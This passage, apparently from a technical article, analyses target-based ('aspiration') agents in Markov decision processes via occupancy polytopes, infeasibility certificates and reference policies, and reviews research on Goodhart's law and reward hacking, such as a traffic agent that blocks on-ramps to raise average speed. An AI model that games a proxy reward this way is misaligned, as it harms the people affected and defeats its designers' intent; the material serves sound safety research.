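Whether a target g is a vertex or lies inside a larger face depends on the state-action pairs used by at least one policy that returns g. The target is a vertex exactly when every policy limited to these pairs returns g. For (3, 1.5), the pairs are rest, travel and run. A policy limited to them can rest forever, which returns (0, 0), so (3, 1.5) is not a vertex. For (6, 3), the only pairs are travel and run, which leave the agent no choice, so (6, 3) is a vertex.

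### Certificates of failure

A weight vector can prove that a target is infeasible by giving it a higher score than any policy achieves. With weights (1, −2), the target (4, 1) scores 4 − 2 = 2, while rest, craft, run and shuttle score 0, −2, 0 and −8. Every other policy's return is a weighted average of these four returns, so no policy scores more than 0.

Such weights exist for every point g outside the return set. Let p be the point of the return set closest to g, and let w = g − p. The whole return set lies on one side of the line through p perpendicular to w, since otherwise the set would contain a point closer to g. For (4, 1), the closest point is (3.6, 1.8), so w = (0.4, −0.8), which is a multiple of (1, −2).

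To check the claim that no policy scores more than 0, one could solve the single-reward problem for the weights w. A longer certificate makes even this unnecessary. It adds a number v(s) for each state, such that

v(s) ≥ w · r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every pair (s, a),

Σ μ(s) v(s) < w · g.

The first line contains the inequalities of the dual linear program, so Σ μ(s) v(s) is an upper bound on every policy's score. The second line puts the target above this bound. In the workshop, v(home) = v(site) = 0 satisfies both lines with the weights (1, −2). The five actions then have weighted rewards of 0, −1, 0, 0 and −12 per step, none of which exceeds 0, so the bound is 0, while the target scores 2. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, either the feasibility program has a solution or a certificate of this kind exists, but not both.

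*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) develops such certificates for model checking, the automatic verification of systems. One of its example questions is whether a system can reach its goal with probability at least 0.9 and run into an error with probability at most 0.2. Model-checking programs have had bugs, so it's useful for users to be able to check an answer independently. If the answer is yes, the certificate is a list of expected frequencies, and the user only has to substitute them into the inequalities. Checking a policy would take more work, because the user would first have to compute the probabilities it produces.

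These certificates concern reachability and long-run averages, not discounted totals. When all the requirements are lower bounds, the certificates' weights are never negative. An agent that must hit a vector exactly can also fail by overshooting, so its certificate may need negative weights. Baier and her co-authors also search for certificates that involve as few states as possible, since these show which part of the system determines the answer. For the target (2, 2), crafting involves only one state, home, while the mixture at the other end of the segment needs both states. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to properties of infinite runs, such as a server answering every request.

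### Targets on the boundary

Hitting a boundary target means maximizing something. The argument has four steps:

1. The return set is convex.
2. If g is on the boundary of a convex set, there is a nonzero weight vector w such that no point of the set scores higher than g. For a polytope, w can be the outward normal of any facet that contains g.
3. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so w · V(π) is the policy's expected return for the single reward w · r(s, a).
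4. A policy that hits g has the expected return w · g for this reward, and no policy has a higher one. The policy is therefore optimal for w · r(s, a).

The argument also applies to policies with memory, however the agent found them. A designer who asks for exactly three parts and 1.5 units of energy gets an agent that behaves optimally for the reward "parts minus twice energy", even if nobody wrote this reward down.

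Step 1 is necessary. An agent restricted to deterministic stationary policies can achieve only four returns in the workshop, and these don't form a convex set. Craft's return (2, 2) is an isolated point of this set, so it's on the boundary, but only the weights (0, 0) make it optimal.

Under the weights (1, −2), a policy's shortfall from the best score is x(craft) + 12 x(go back), so a policy that hits the target (3, 1.5) never crafts and never goes back. It must then make all three parts by running, which requires x(run) = 1/2. The flow equations determine the other entries, so the only possible occupancy measure is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

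Several policies have this occupancy measure, including the coin toss between rest and run and its stationary counterpart. The agent can also rest once, travel and then run forever, which returns (3, 1.5) every time. But all of these policies take any given action equally often in expectation, so the designer can't ask for less of one action and more of another.

A vertex is optimal for a wider range of weights than a point partway along a side. Run is the best policy for all weights between (1, −2) and (1, 6), including (1, 0). An agent with the target (6, 3) therefore can't be told apart from one that maximizes parts and ignores energy.

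Targets on the Pareto front are a common special case. Luo and Pappas prove that the front lies on the boundary of the achievable set, because a small step from an interior point can improve all metrics at once. A designer who picks a target from the front therefore gets an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the metrics, with weights of the preferred signs.

### Targets in the interior

Step 2 fails at an interior point because no nonconstant linear function reaches its maximum there. For example, the point (2, 2) scores 2 under the weights (1, 0), while run scores 6.

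Many occupancy measures usually share an interior return. The set of all occupancy measures that yield a given return vector g is called the fibre over g. It is itself a polytope, since the feasibility program describes it by linear equations and inequalities. For a target in the interior,

dimension of the fibre = dimension of the occupancy polytope − dimension of the return set.

To see this, suppose an occupancy measure x has return g and lies in the interior of the occupancy polytope. We can move a little from x in any direction that keeps the flow equations satisfied. The return stays the same for exactly those directions that the reward matrix R maps to zero. By the rank–nullity theorem, these directions form a space whose dimension is the difference between the two dimensions in the formula.

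In the workshop, the occupancy polytope has dimension 3 and the return set has dimension 2, so the fibre over (2, 2) has dimension 1. It is the segment from craft to the mixture of rest, run and shuttle. Halfway along, at b = 1/12, the occupancy measure is (5/12, 1, 1/3, 1/6, 1/12). Its stationary policy works as follows:

- at home, rest with probability 5/21, craft with probability 12/21 and travel with probability 4/21;
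- at the site, run with probability 2/3 and go back with probability 1/3.

Larger processes leave much more freedom in how to meet a target. With 20 reachable states and three actions in each, the occupancy polytope has dimension 40. A target for two independent metrics leaves a fibre of dimension 38, and each further independent metric removes one dimension. This freedom does not necessarily make an agent safer.

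For a target g on the boundary, the same formula applies to faces. Let F be the smallest face of the return set that contains g. The occupancy measures with returns in F form a face of the occupancy polytope, and the dimension of the fibre is the dimension of that face minus the dimension of F. For example, (3, 1.5) lies on a side of the triangle, and the occupancy measures with returns on that side form a single edge of the tetrahedron, so the fibre has dimension 1 − 1 = 0.

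More than one occupancy measure can achieve a boundary target when the rewards make returns line up along a side. If each craft used only half a unit of energy, craft's return would lie on the same side as (3, 1.5). A triangle of occupancy measures would then map to that side, and the fibre over (3, 1.5) would have dimension 2 − 1 = 1. The agent could replace some of its runs with crafts and still maximize parts minus twice energy.

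### Metrics that are tied together

If one metric determines another, the return set is flat and the classification needs care. Suppose the workshop also records its energy bill, at a price of 2 per unit. The return vectors now have three components, but the third is always twice the second, so the return set is a triangle in three-dimensional space. Every point of the triangle is on its boundary in the ordinary sense, including (2, 2, 4), the new return of craft.

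The boundary argument would then apply to every target, but its conclusion would be trivial. The weights (0, 2, −1) give every policy a score of 0, so every policy maximizes the weighted sum. Step 2 must therefore require weights that don't give all policies the same score. Such weights exist exactly when g is on the relative boundary, meaning the edge of the set within its own plane. So (2, 2, 4) is an interior target, just as (2, 2) was. The fibre still has dimension 1, because the formula uses the dimension of the return set, not the number of metrics.

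The flatness of the achievable set also makes new targets infeasible. For example, no policy achieves the vector (2, 2, 5), which represents two units of energy and a bill of 5, because the weights (0, −2, 1) give it a score of 1 and give every policy a score of 0.

Some ties are less obvious. Suppose the two metrics are the discounted numbers of steps at home and at the site. Neither is a multiple of the other, but they always sum to 2, so the return set is the segment from (2, 0) to (1, 1). A target such as (1.5, 0.5) is in the segment's relative interior, and its fibre has dimension 3 − 1 = 2. If more time in each place counts as better, every point on the segment is Pareto optimal, since a gain in one place is a loss in the other. So in a flat return set, a target can be on the Pareto front without forcing the agent to maximize anything that distinguishes between policies. Luo and Pappas's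 argument doesn't rule this out, because it relies on a small ball around an interior point.

The program with x(s, a) ≥ t handles ties automatically. It gives a positive t for points in the relative interior and has no solution for points outside the plane.

### Does every policy maximize something?

A policy that hits (2, 2) by always crafting still maximizes a reward, such as 1 per craft. Likewise, the mixture of rest, run and shuttle is optimal for a reward of −1 per craft. But neither reward is a weighted sum of parts and energy.

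The objection holds only trivially for policies between these two. They use all five state-action pairs, so their occupancy measures are in the interior of the occupancy polytope, where a linear function reaches its maximum only if it is constant on the polytope. These policies are therefore optimal only for rewards under which all policies tie. One such reward is zero everywhere. Another gives −1 for travelling, 1 for running and 2 for going back, and its expected return is 0 under every policy because of the flow equation for the site.

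An agent that hits its target does optimize something, because it minimizes the distance between its expected return and the target. But this distance is not a sum of rewards earned step by step, and every point in the fibre over the target minimizes it. Minimizing the distance does not favor the corners of the return set over its middle.

"Non-maximizing" is therefore relative to the chosen metrics. It means that no weighted sum of these metrics is at its maximum, except a sum that is the same for all policies. The choice of metrics can change the verdict on a given policy. Suppose that the workshop counts handmade parts as a third metric:

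| Policy with return (2, 2) | Return with handmade parts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| craft | (2, 2, 2) | vertex |
| mixture of rest, run and shuttle | (2, 2, 0) | inside a facet |
| halfway between them | (2, 2, 1) | interior |

Adding a metric can move a policy's return from the interior of the achievable set to its boundary, but dropping one cannot, because linear projections map interior points to interior points.

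The last row also shows that an interior target can determine the occupancy measure. With three metrics, the return set has dimension 3, the same as the occupancy polytope, so each achievable return vector comes from exactly one occupancy measure. A policy that returns (2, 2, 1) maximizes no nonconstant weighted sum, but its returns still determine its occupancy measure.

### Target sets

Designers rarely need an exact vector, so the target can be a convex set G. If G has flat sides, we replace the equation Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) = g with the linear inequalities that define G, and the feasibility program remains linear. If G has a curved boundary, like a disc, the program is convex but no longer linear.

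Dima and colleagues use such sets to bound the probabilities of events. Each metric is 0 until the process ends, and then equals 1 if a certain event has happened and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is the probability of that event. The target set can require a probability of at least 0.9 for each desirable event and at most 0.05 for each undesirable one. The events may overlap.

A target set G can also miss the return set, touch only its boundary or reach its interior. If it misses, a weighted sum again certifies that the target is infeasible. For "at least four parts for at most one unit of energy", every target vector scores at least 2 under the weights (1, −2), while no policy scores above 0. "At least four parts for at most two units of energy" touches the return set only at (4, 2), so every policy that meets it maximizes parts minus twice energy. More generally, if G contains no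 interior point of the return set, every policy that meets the target maximizes the same nonconstant weighted sum.

The target "at least two parts for at most two units of energy" is less restrictive. The achievable vectors that meet it form a triangle with corners (2, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 2). The triangle's area is 1, one twelfth of the return set's area of 12. Its side from (2, 1) to (4, 2) lies on the boundary of the return set, and the rest of the triangle is in the return set's interior. An agent can therefore meet the target without maximizing any weighted sum, for example by achieving the triangle's centroid, (8/3, 5/3).

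Whether it does so depends on how the agent chooses among the achievable vectors. It ends up at (4, 2) if it makes as many parts as the target set allows, and at (2, 1) if it uses as little energy as possible. Both points are on the boundary, so a harmless-looking tie-break can make the agent a maximizer again even when it has an interior option. Maximizing t in the program with x(s, a) ≥ t avoids this, because the largest t is positive whenever the set contains an interior point.

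Some conditions aren't convex, such as "the expected number of parts is at most one or at least five", but we can split them into convex pieces and test each one separately. A randomized policy that makes either no parts or six in each run doesn't meet this condition if its expected number is three. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* uses this splitting to handle any combination of "and", "or" and "not", but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the condition.

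### Reference simplices

Dima and colleagues work with a simplex inside the return set so that they don't have to compute the whole set. A simplex is the convex hull of d + 1 points in general position, which is a segment for d = 1, a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3. Their processes are finite, acyclic and undiscounted, but the geometry is the same.

For any feasible target set, there are d + 1 deterministic stationary policies whose returns have a convex hull that intersects the set. This follows from Carathéodory's theorem, since any achievable vector in the target set is a convex combination of at most d + 1 such returns. With a single metric, we can take the policies with the smallest and largest returns, and the convex hull of those two returns is the entire return set.

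The theorem guarantees only that the hull and the target set share at least one point. For the target "at least two parts for at most two units of energy", the policies rest, craft and run span a triangle that contains every achievable vector in the target set. Craft, run and shuttle also span a triangle that meets the target set, but only at (2, 2), so an agent using this triangle has only one return that satisfies the target.

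The d + 1 policies are called reference policies. In every later state, their expected remaining totals also span a simplex, and the agent keeps its target within the simplex of its current state. Suppose the agent has chosen an action and its target has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on three reference policies. When it sees the next state, its new target is the point with the same weights in that state's simplex. The new targets equal the old one when they are averaged over the possible next states and the step's rewards are added.

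This rule requires unique weights, so Dima and colleagues assume that all reference simplices have full dimension d. They argue that this is almost certain if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences. The assumption fails when metrics are tied together, and also at the end of the process. If an action leads straight to a terminal state, all reference policies have the same expected total after it, and the simplex shrinks to a point. If the target is a single vector, the agent can avoid the problem by storing the weights instead of the vector.

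### The search for reference policies

An earlier sketch of the idea, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, picks weight vectors whose convex hull contains the origin and uses the policies that maximize the correspondingly weighted returns. This can miss a feasible target. In the workshop, the weights (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−2, 1) surround the origin, but run is optimal for the first two and shuttle for the third. Mixing these two policies gives only returns on the segment from (6, 3) to (0, 4), which doesn't contain (2, 2).

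Dima and colleagues instead search until the reference policies surround the target. They first find a feasible point x in the target set and pick a random direction y. They then repeat these steps:

1. Construct a deterministic policy by working backwards from the end of the process. In each state, choose the action for which the expected remaining total, minus a share of x, points most nearly in the direction y. The share depends on the fraction of the steps still to come.
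2. Once there are at least d + 1 policies, use a linear program to check whether x is in the convex hull of their returns. If it is, the program's solution picks out d + 1 policies that suffice, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, draw an arrow of length 1 from each return found so far towards x. The average of these arrows is the new direction y.

The new direction points from the returns already found towards x and beyond, where a return is still missing. Step 1 is a heuristic, since choosing the best angle in each state separately may not give the best angle overall. Unlike the classification of targets, the search also depends on the units of the metrics, because counting dozens of parts instead of single parts changes the angles.

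Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a bound on the number of rounds, but they give a benchmark that assumes each return lies in a uniformly random direction from x. Under this assumption, the search stops as soon as no half-space with x on its boundary contains all the returns. Wendel proved in 1962 that the probability that k random directions all fit into a half-space equals the probability of fewer than d heads in k − 1 fair coin tosses. The number of policies needed therefore has the same distribution as 1 plus the number of tosses until the d-th head, and its average is 2d + 1.

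Dima and colleagues tested the search on random trees with ten steps. Each state had two actions and each action had two possible next states, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, terminal states. Each reward component was uniformly random between 0 and 1, and the target was 5 on every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from one to eight, and the average number of policies was always below 2d + 1. With eight metrics, at least nine policies are necessary, and the search needed fewer than 17 on average. They conjecture that the average also grows linearly with d in other well-behaved random environments.

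The target in these tests was easy. Ten rewards that average 1/2 add up to 5, so the target was close to what an agent gets by acting at random, and probably deep inside the return set. The benchmark no longer applies near the boundary, where most returns lie on one side of the target. In the workshop, the hull contains (3, 1.5) only if the search has found both rest and run, however many other policies it has tried.

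### Finding a policy by trial and error

All these methods need the transition probabilities. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, look for a policy that meets a convex target set when the agent can only learn from experience. Their algorithm first treats targets that are cones, meaning convex sets that contain all nonnegative multiples of their points, such as "at least as many parts as units of energy". In each round, it does the following:

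1. It takes a weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which every vector in the target set scores at least zero.
2. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy with a high weighted return, and estimates this policy's return vector.
3. It subtracts a small multiple of this vector from w and moves to the nearest permitted weight vector. Metrics that the policy supplied in abundance thus lose weight.

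The algorithm returns a mixed policy that draws one of the policies from all rounds with equal probability. If even the best policy in some round scores below zero, the target is infeasible, and w certifies this. In practice, the algorithm allows for learning and estimation errors before reporting infeasibility. Adding a constant metric turns other bounded convex targets into cones.

After T rounds, the distance to a feasible target is at most a constant divided by √T, plus the errors from learning and estimation. For the workshop and the cone above, the constant is about 13.4, so this worst-case bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 after 18,000 rounds. In a small grid world where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks, the algorithm met its safety limit after about 8,000 samples, roughly as fast as a method that maximizes reward under the same limit. It could also keep the rover's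 visits spread almost evenly over part of the grid, a condition that the other method can't express.

Dima and colleagues point out that with this kind of guarantee, the number of learning passes needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε². If their conjecture is right, their own approach finds reference policies in a number of passes proportional to d, and the agent then hits its target exactly in expectation. That comparison assumes accurate values for the reference policies. If the agent has to learn these values, their errors carry over to its return.

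## What an interior target does and does not guarantee

An agent with an interior target does not have to maximize any weighted sum of the metrics. Many policies usually achieve such a target, including some that are lotteries over extreme policies, and they can differ greatly in ways the metrics don't measure. Whether the agent is safer than a maximizer therefore depends on how it chooses among these policies.

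### The case for interior targets

The argument comes from SatisfIA, a research project on target-based agents that Jobst Heitzig helped to start, and from the paper by Dima and colleagues, which Heitzig co-wrote. It has four premises:

- It may be impossible to write down an objective that is safe to maximize.
- An agent that maximizes a flawed objective tends towards extreme behaviour.
- A target leaves the agent many policies to choose from.
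- General safety criteria can pick out cautious policies without a full account of human values.

SatisfIA gives four reasons to doubt that anyone can supply a safe objective. There may be no moral truths that everyone could accept. People have long tried to agree on values and failed. Even an agreed objective might be too complex to write as a computable function, and even if someone wrote it down, it might be impossible to verify that the agent follows it. These reasons show that the task is hard but do not prove it impossible, and SatisfIA presents this doubt as a concern that motivates its research. The project therefore adopts the working hypothesis that a highly capable agent must not maximize any function of the world's state or history. The project might still let the agent maximize a function of its own policy, such as entropy, a measure of randomness.

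The fibre over an interior target usually has many dimensions, which leaves the agent freedom in how it meets the target. But the fibre can be very small if the target is close to the boundary. In the workshop, (5.9, 3) is an interior target near run's return of (6, 3). The flow equations then require x(run) to lie between 0.98 and 0.984, and x(craft) can't exceed 0.02. An agent with this target behaves almost exactly like one that maximizes parts, whatever safety criteria it uses.

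The premise about general safety criteria has the least support. SatisfIA's examples of such criteria are the amount of randomization, the amount of change to the environment, the novelty of the behaviour and the agent's ability to change the world drastically. According to its own 2024 description, the project was exploratory and had no clear conclusions.

SatisfIA calls an agent a maximizer only if its decision algorithm passes an objective to an optimizer and carries out the result. An agent with the target (6, 3) need not be a maximizer by this definition, even though it behaves exactly as a maximizer of parts would. Avoiding maximizing behaviour therefore requires not only removing the optimizer but also choosing a target well inside the return set.

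### Goodhart's law on the occupancy polytope

The premise about extreme behaviour has the most evidence. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the occupancy polytope to explain geometrically how pursuing a proxy reward harms the true one. Both rewards are linear functions on the polytope, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. In this explanation, training starts at an interior point, such as the policy that gives all actions equal probability, and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

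1. In the interior, the path is a straight line in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees, the true reward also rises.
2. At the boundary, the path turns and follows the face it has hit, as nearly in the proxy's direction as the face allows.
3. The true reward may now fall. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's outward normal.
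4. The path turns again at every further face. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance, and a fall in the true reward becomes more likely.

The workshop's triangle gives a two-dimensional version, in which we move the return vector instead of the occupancy measure. Let the proxy be parts, and let the true reward be parts minus three times energy. Starting from (2, 2), the path runs right until it reaches the side at (4, 2), and the true reward rises from −4 to −2. The path then follows the side to (6, 3), where the true reward is −3. The angle between the two rewards is 71.6 degrees, which is larger than the 63.4 degrees between the proxy and the side's normal. If the true reward is instead parts minus energy, its angle to the proxy is 45 degrees, and it rises along the whole path.

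In this account, the harm begins only at the boundary. Moving from (2, 2) to (4, 2) improves both rewards, so an agent that stays at the interior point gets less true reward. The geometry supports stopping before the path has followed the boundary too far, which is a weaker conclusion than preferring interior targets. The argument also assumes an angle below 90 degrees, and designers can't check that assumption for a harm they haven't thought of.

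Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as optimization pressure on a proxy increases. They used grid worlds, grids with a cliff, trees, and processes with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each process, they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions. They then trained on each proxy at 27 levels of optimization pressure, from nearly random behaviour to nearly optimal. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop. This share depends on how far the proxies are from the true reward, and all the rewards were random, so we can't use it to estimate how often proxies designed by people fail.

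The geometry also gives a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its gain in the steepest direction. Training further would lower some reward within θ of the proxy. In the triangle, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance at first and 0.89 along the side. With θ at 71.6 degrees, the threshold is 0.95, so training stops at (4, 2). For any θ below 90 degrees, training reaches the boundary before it stops.

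In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop but also gave up true reward, on average about 10% in the random processes and 44% in the cliff grids. If the designer underestimates the angle, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Later work mostly keeps the maximizer and penalizes it for moving away from a base policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes among ordinary drivers. An agent that maximizes average speed makes cars block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway fast but leaves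 other drivers stuck.

Their penalty uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures. If p and q are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, scaled to sum to 1, then

χ² = Σ p(s, a)² / q(s, a) − 1.

To see why this helps, shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Suppose the new policy raises the proxy's mean to m. The proxy part contributes rm to the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can't subtract more than √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²), so

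true reward ≥ rm − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²).

With r = 0.6 and m = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.2 standard deviations if χ² is 1.25, but it may fall by as much as 0.2 if χ² is 2. This form of the bound comes from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). Laidlaw and colleagues proved a slightly weaker bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulators. These are the median true rewards in three of them, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

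| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| proxy with χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| proxy with χ² penalty on occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Penalizing action probabilities did not improve on the base policy in the glucose simulator, where slightly smaller insulin doses at each step eventually lead to very different glucose levels. The occupancy penalty depends on the states the agent reaches, so it reflects this drift. The table shows the best penalty strength for each method, which designers couldn't identify in practice without knowing the true reward.

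Liu and colleagues maximize the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their policies beat those of Laidlaw and colleagues on worst-case reward, as expected given their training objective, and stayed competitive on the actual true reward. The guarantee covers only state-action pairs that the base policy visits. For other pairs, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which can be arbitrarily bad there.

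Other results show the limits of penalties. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that is far from optimal, because optimization changes which states the agent visits. They also prove that similar problems persist under policy regularization. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recalls a result about the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual penalty in training language models. If extreme rewards are not rare enough, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. Rewards in a finite process are bounded, but a rare state with a very large proxy reward can have a similar effect.

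With a good base policy and an estimate of the correlation, penalized maximization gives a lower bound on the true reward. An interior target requires neither, but by itself it gives no such bound.

### Lotteries over maximizers

An agent can achieve an interior target in expectation by drawing an extreme policy at random. The mixture of rest, run and shuttle has an expected return of (2, 2). Each of these three policies maximizes some weighted sum of parts and energy, so the agent behaves like a maximizer in any single episode.

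Miryoosefi and colleagues' method for convex constraints produces such lotteries by design. Each round adds a policy that is optimal for the current weights, and the equal mixture of these policies approaches the target set.

Suppose the workshop must make exactly as many parts as it uses units of energy. The weights are then always a positive or negative multiple of (1, −1). Run is optimal for positive multiples and makes three parts too many, while shuttle is optimal for negative multiples and uses four units of energy too many. The method therefore ends up near a mixture of 4/7 run and 3/7 shuttle, which returns about (3.43, 3.43). Craft meets the target in every episode, but no nonzero weights make it optimal, so the method can select it only through a tie when the weights are zero.

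Miryoosefi and colleagues also give a version that accepts any policy with a weighted return of at least zero, up to a small error. Craft scores exactly zero for the weights (1, −1), so this version could accept it and would then stay with it. They used this version in their experiments and stopped each round of learning once the policy was good enough. The method therefore doesn't need policies that fully maximize the weighted return, but it doesn't favor moderate policies.

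Dima and colleagues address the problem of lotteries by limiting variance. In their simple method, the agent prefers actions after which its remaining target changes little. A more thorough method computes the expected squared total with a Bellman-style recursion. With either method, the agent would favour craft, which has zero variance, over the mixture, in which the number of parts has variance 8.

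A limit on the variance is not linear in x. In a finite-horizon process, we can make it linear by including the running total of each reward in the state. The square of a final total is then an ordinary reward, and since the target already fixes the mean, the variance limit becomes a linear constraint. Including the totals makes the state space much larger.

### Linear criteria over the fibre

Suppose the agent must hit (2, 2) and the designer adds a secondary criterion. The fibre is the segment

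x = (5b, 2 − 12b, 4b, 2b, b), with b between 0 and 1/6,

and the discounted number of visits to the site is 3b. An agent that minimizes these visits picks b = 0, which is craft. An agent that maximizes them picks b = 1/6, the mixture of rest, run and shuttle. Any other linear criterion also picks one of these two ends, unless it is constant along the segment.

A linear criterion over a fibre generally has its optimum at an extreme point. If the fibre were a face of the occupancy polytope, this point would correspond to a deterministic policy, because the extreme points of a face are also extreme points of the polytope. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses this fact in a proof. A fibre over an interior target is usually not a face, so its extreme points may require randomization, with at most one extra action per metric.

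Such an agent is again a maximizer of a single reward. By linear programming duality, there are weights on the metrics for which its policy maximizes the criterion plus the weighted sum. For the agent that maximizes site visits, this reward is

site visits − parts/12 − energy/6.

Rest, run and shuttle all score 0, and craft scores −1/2. The target only determines how the agent mixes the three tied policies. If we count the criterion as a third metric, the agent's return vector lies on the boundary of the new return set.

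A criterion can be linear in x even when it doesn't look linear. Dima and colleagues propose the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future. For each state, it is the largest possible entropy of the future trajectory. Because this value doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy, its expected discounted sum is linear in x.

When transitions are deterministic, the recursion gives the logarithm of the number of action sequences still available. With three decisions left, the workshop's agent has 21 sequences from home and 13 from the site, so the site has the lower potential. An agent that minimized the discounted sum of these potentials at (2, 2) would therefore choose the mixture over craft. An agent that wanted to avoid the site would choose the opposite end of the fibre.

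Dima and colleagues warn against letting the minimization of safety criteria completely determine the actions, for the same reason they distrust maximization in general.

### Soft choices and default policies

Dima and colleagues suggest a softmin rule as an alternative. It combines the safety criteria into a loss for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). A larger β favors low-loss actions more strongly, and as β goes to infinity, the rule becomes plain minimization.

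The agent must still hit its target, so it can't always follow the softmin rule's choice. With one metric, suppose the remaining target is 5. The softmin rule picks an action that allows expected totals from 6 to 9, and another action allows expected totals from 1 to 4. The agent then takes each action with probability 1/2 and aims for 6 after the first and 4 after the second. With several metrics, the algorithm draws one candidate freely and others that pull towards each reference policy. A linear program then gives the free candidate as much probability as the target allows.

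Dima and colleagues see randomization as a safety measure, because an action drawn at random is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. But Heitzig's group concedes that unsafe ways to meet a target may not be rare enough for this to work. If one acceptable action has loss 0 and 100 others have loss 1, the softmin rule with β = 2 selects one of the 100 with probability 93%. Reducing that probability below 1% requires β above 9.2, which makes the rule close to minimization. The group therefore wants safety criteria to guide the choice among policies and regards targets as only a possible part of a safety plan.

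Staying near a default policy is another way to avoid the ends of the fibre. Dima and colleagues suggest a policy learned from people doing similar tasks, and measure the distance by the KL divergence between action probabilities, added up over the whole run. The χ² divergence between occupancy measures serves the same purpose and is easier to calculate by hand. Let the workshop's default give equal probability to all actions in each state. Its occupancy measure is (6/11, 6/11, 6/11, 2/11, 2/11). Along the fibre over (2, 2), the divergence from it is

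χ² = 11/12 × (200b² − 48b + 4) − 1.

This is 2.67 for craft and 0.43 for the mixture. Its minimum is 0.027, at b = 0.12. At that point the agent uses all five actions, so its policy is optimal only for a reward under which all policies tie.

The criteria differ in how they depend on x:

| Criterion | Dependence on x |
|---|---|
| expected uses of an action or visits to a state | linear |
| expected sum of disordering potentials | linear |
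| minimum count for every state-action pair | linear constraints |
| expected KL divergence from default action probabilities | convex, not linear |
| χ² divergence from a default occupancy measure | convex, not linear |
| variance of a return | not determined by x |

Minimum counts can keep the agent away from the corners. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) uses a shrunken occupancy polytope that excludes the original corners, and finds that shrinking it by a small enough amount causes little loss. In the workshop, a minimum of 0.05 for each count restricts b to values between 0.05 and 0.1625. An agent that minimizes site visits still chooses an endpoint of this shorter segment, but it now uses every action.

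Optimizing a convex criterion can still produce a lottery over policies. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) describes a standard method that solves a series of single-reward problems and mixes the resulting policies. The average occupancy measure may be moderate even if every policy in the mixture is extreme. Converting the mixture into a randomized stationary policy removes the single draw at the start and keeps the same occupancy measure x, but it doesn't limit the variance of the returns.

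### Harms that no metric records

The return set contains no information about harms outside the metrics. Suppose that each visit to the site disturbs nesting birds and no metric records this. Policies that return (2, 2) make between 0 and 1/2 discounted visits to the site, and all of them meet the target equally well. An agent that maximizes parts makes one visit, which is worse for the birds. But if the unrecorded harm is fumes from crafting, the maximizer causes none, while an agent with the target (2, 2) may craft all the time. An interior target can therefore be better or worse than maximization, depending on the harm. It can also be very large, since a trillion paperclips might be an interior target for a sufficiently capable agent.

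A more general concern about maximizers comes from Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which models an agent that divides its effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation measures. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent under-invests most severely in the unmeasured dimensions. An agent that has met its target has no such incentive to neglect them, but the target doesn't guarantee their quality either.

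If designers suspect a particular harm, they can add it as a metric or minimize it over the fibre. For harms they haven't thought of, the best available option is to keep the agent near a default policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected rate of any harm that depends on states and actions then differs from its rate under the default by at most √χ² times the harm's standard deviation under the default. At b = 0.12 in the workshop, this is 0.16 standard deviations for the birds, the fumes and any other such harm. The bound is only relative to the default, so if the default policy is harmful, the agent may be about as harmful.
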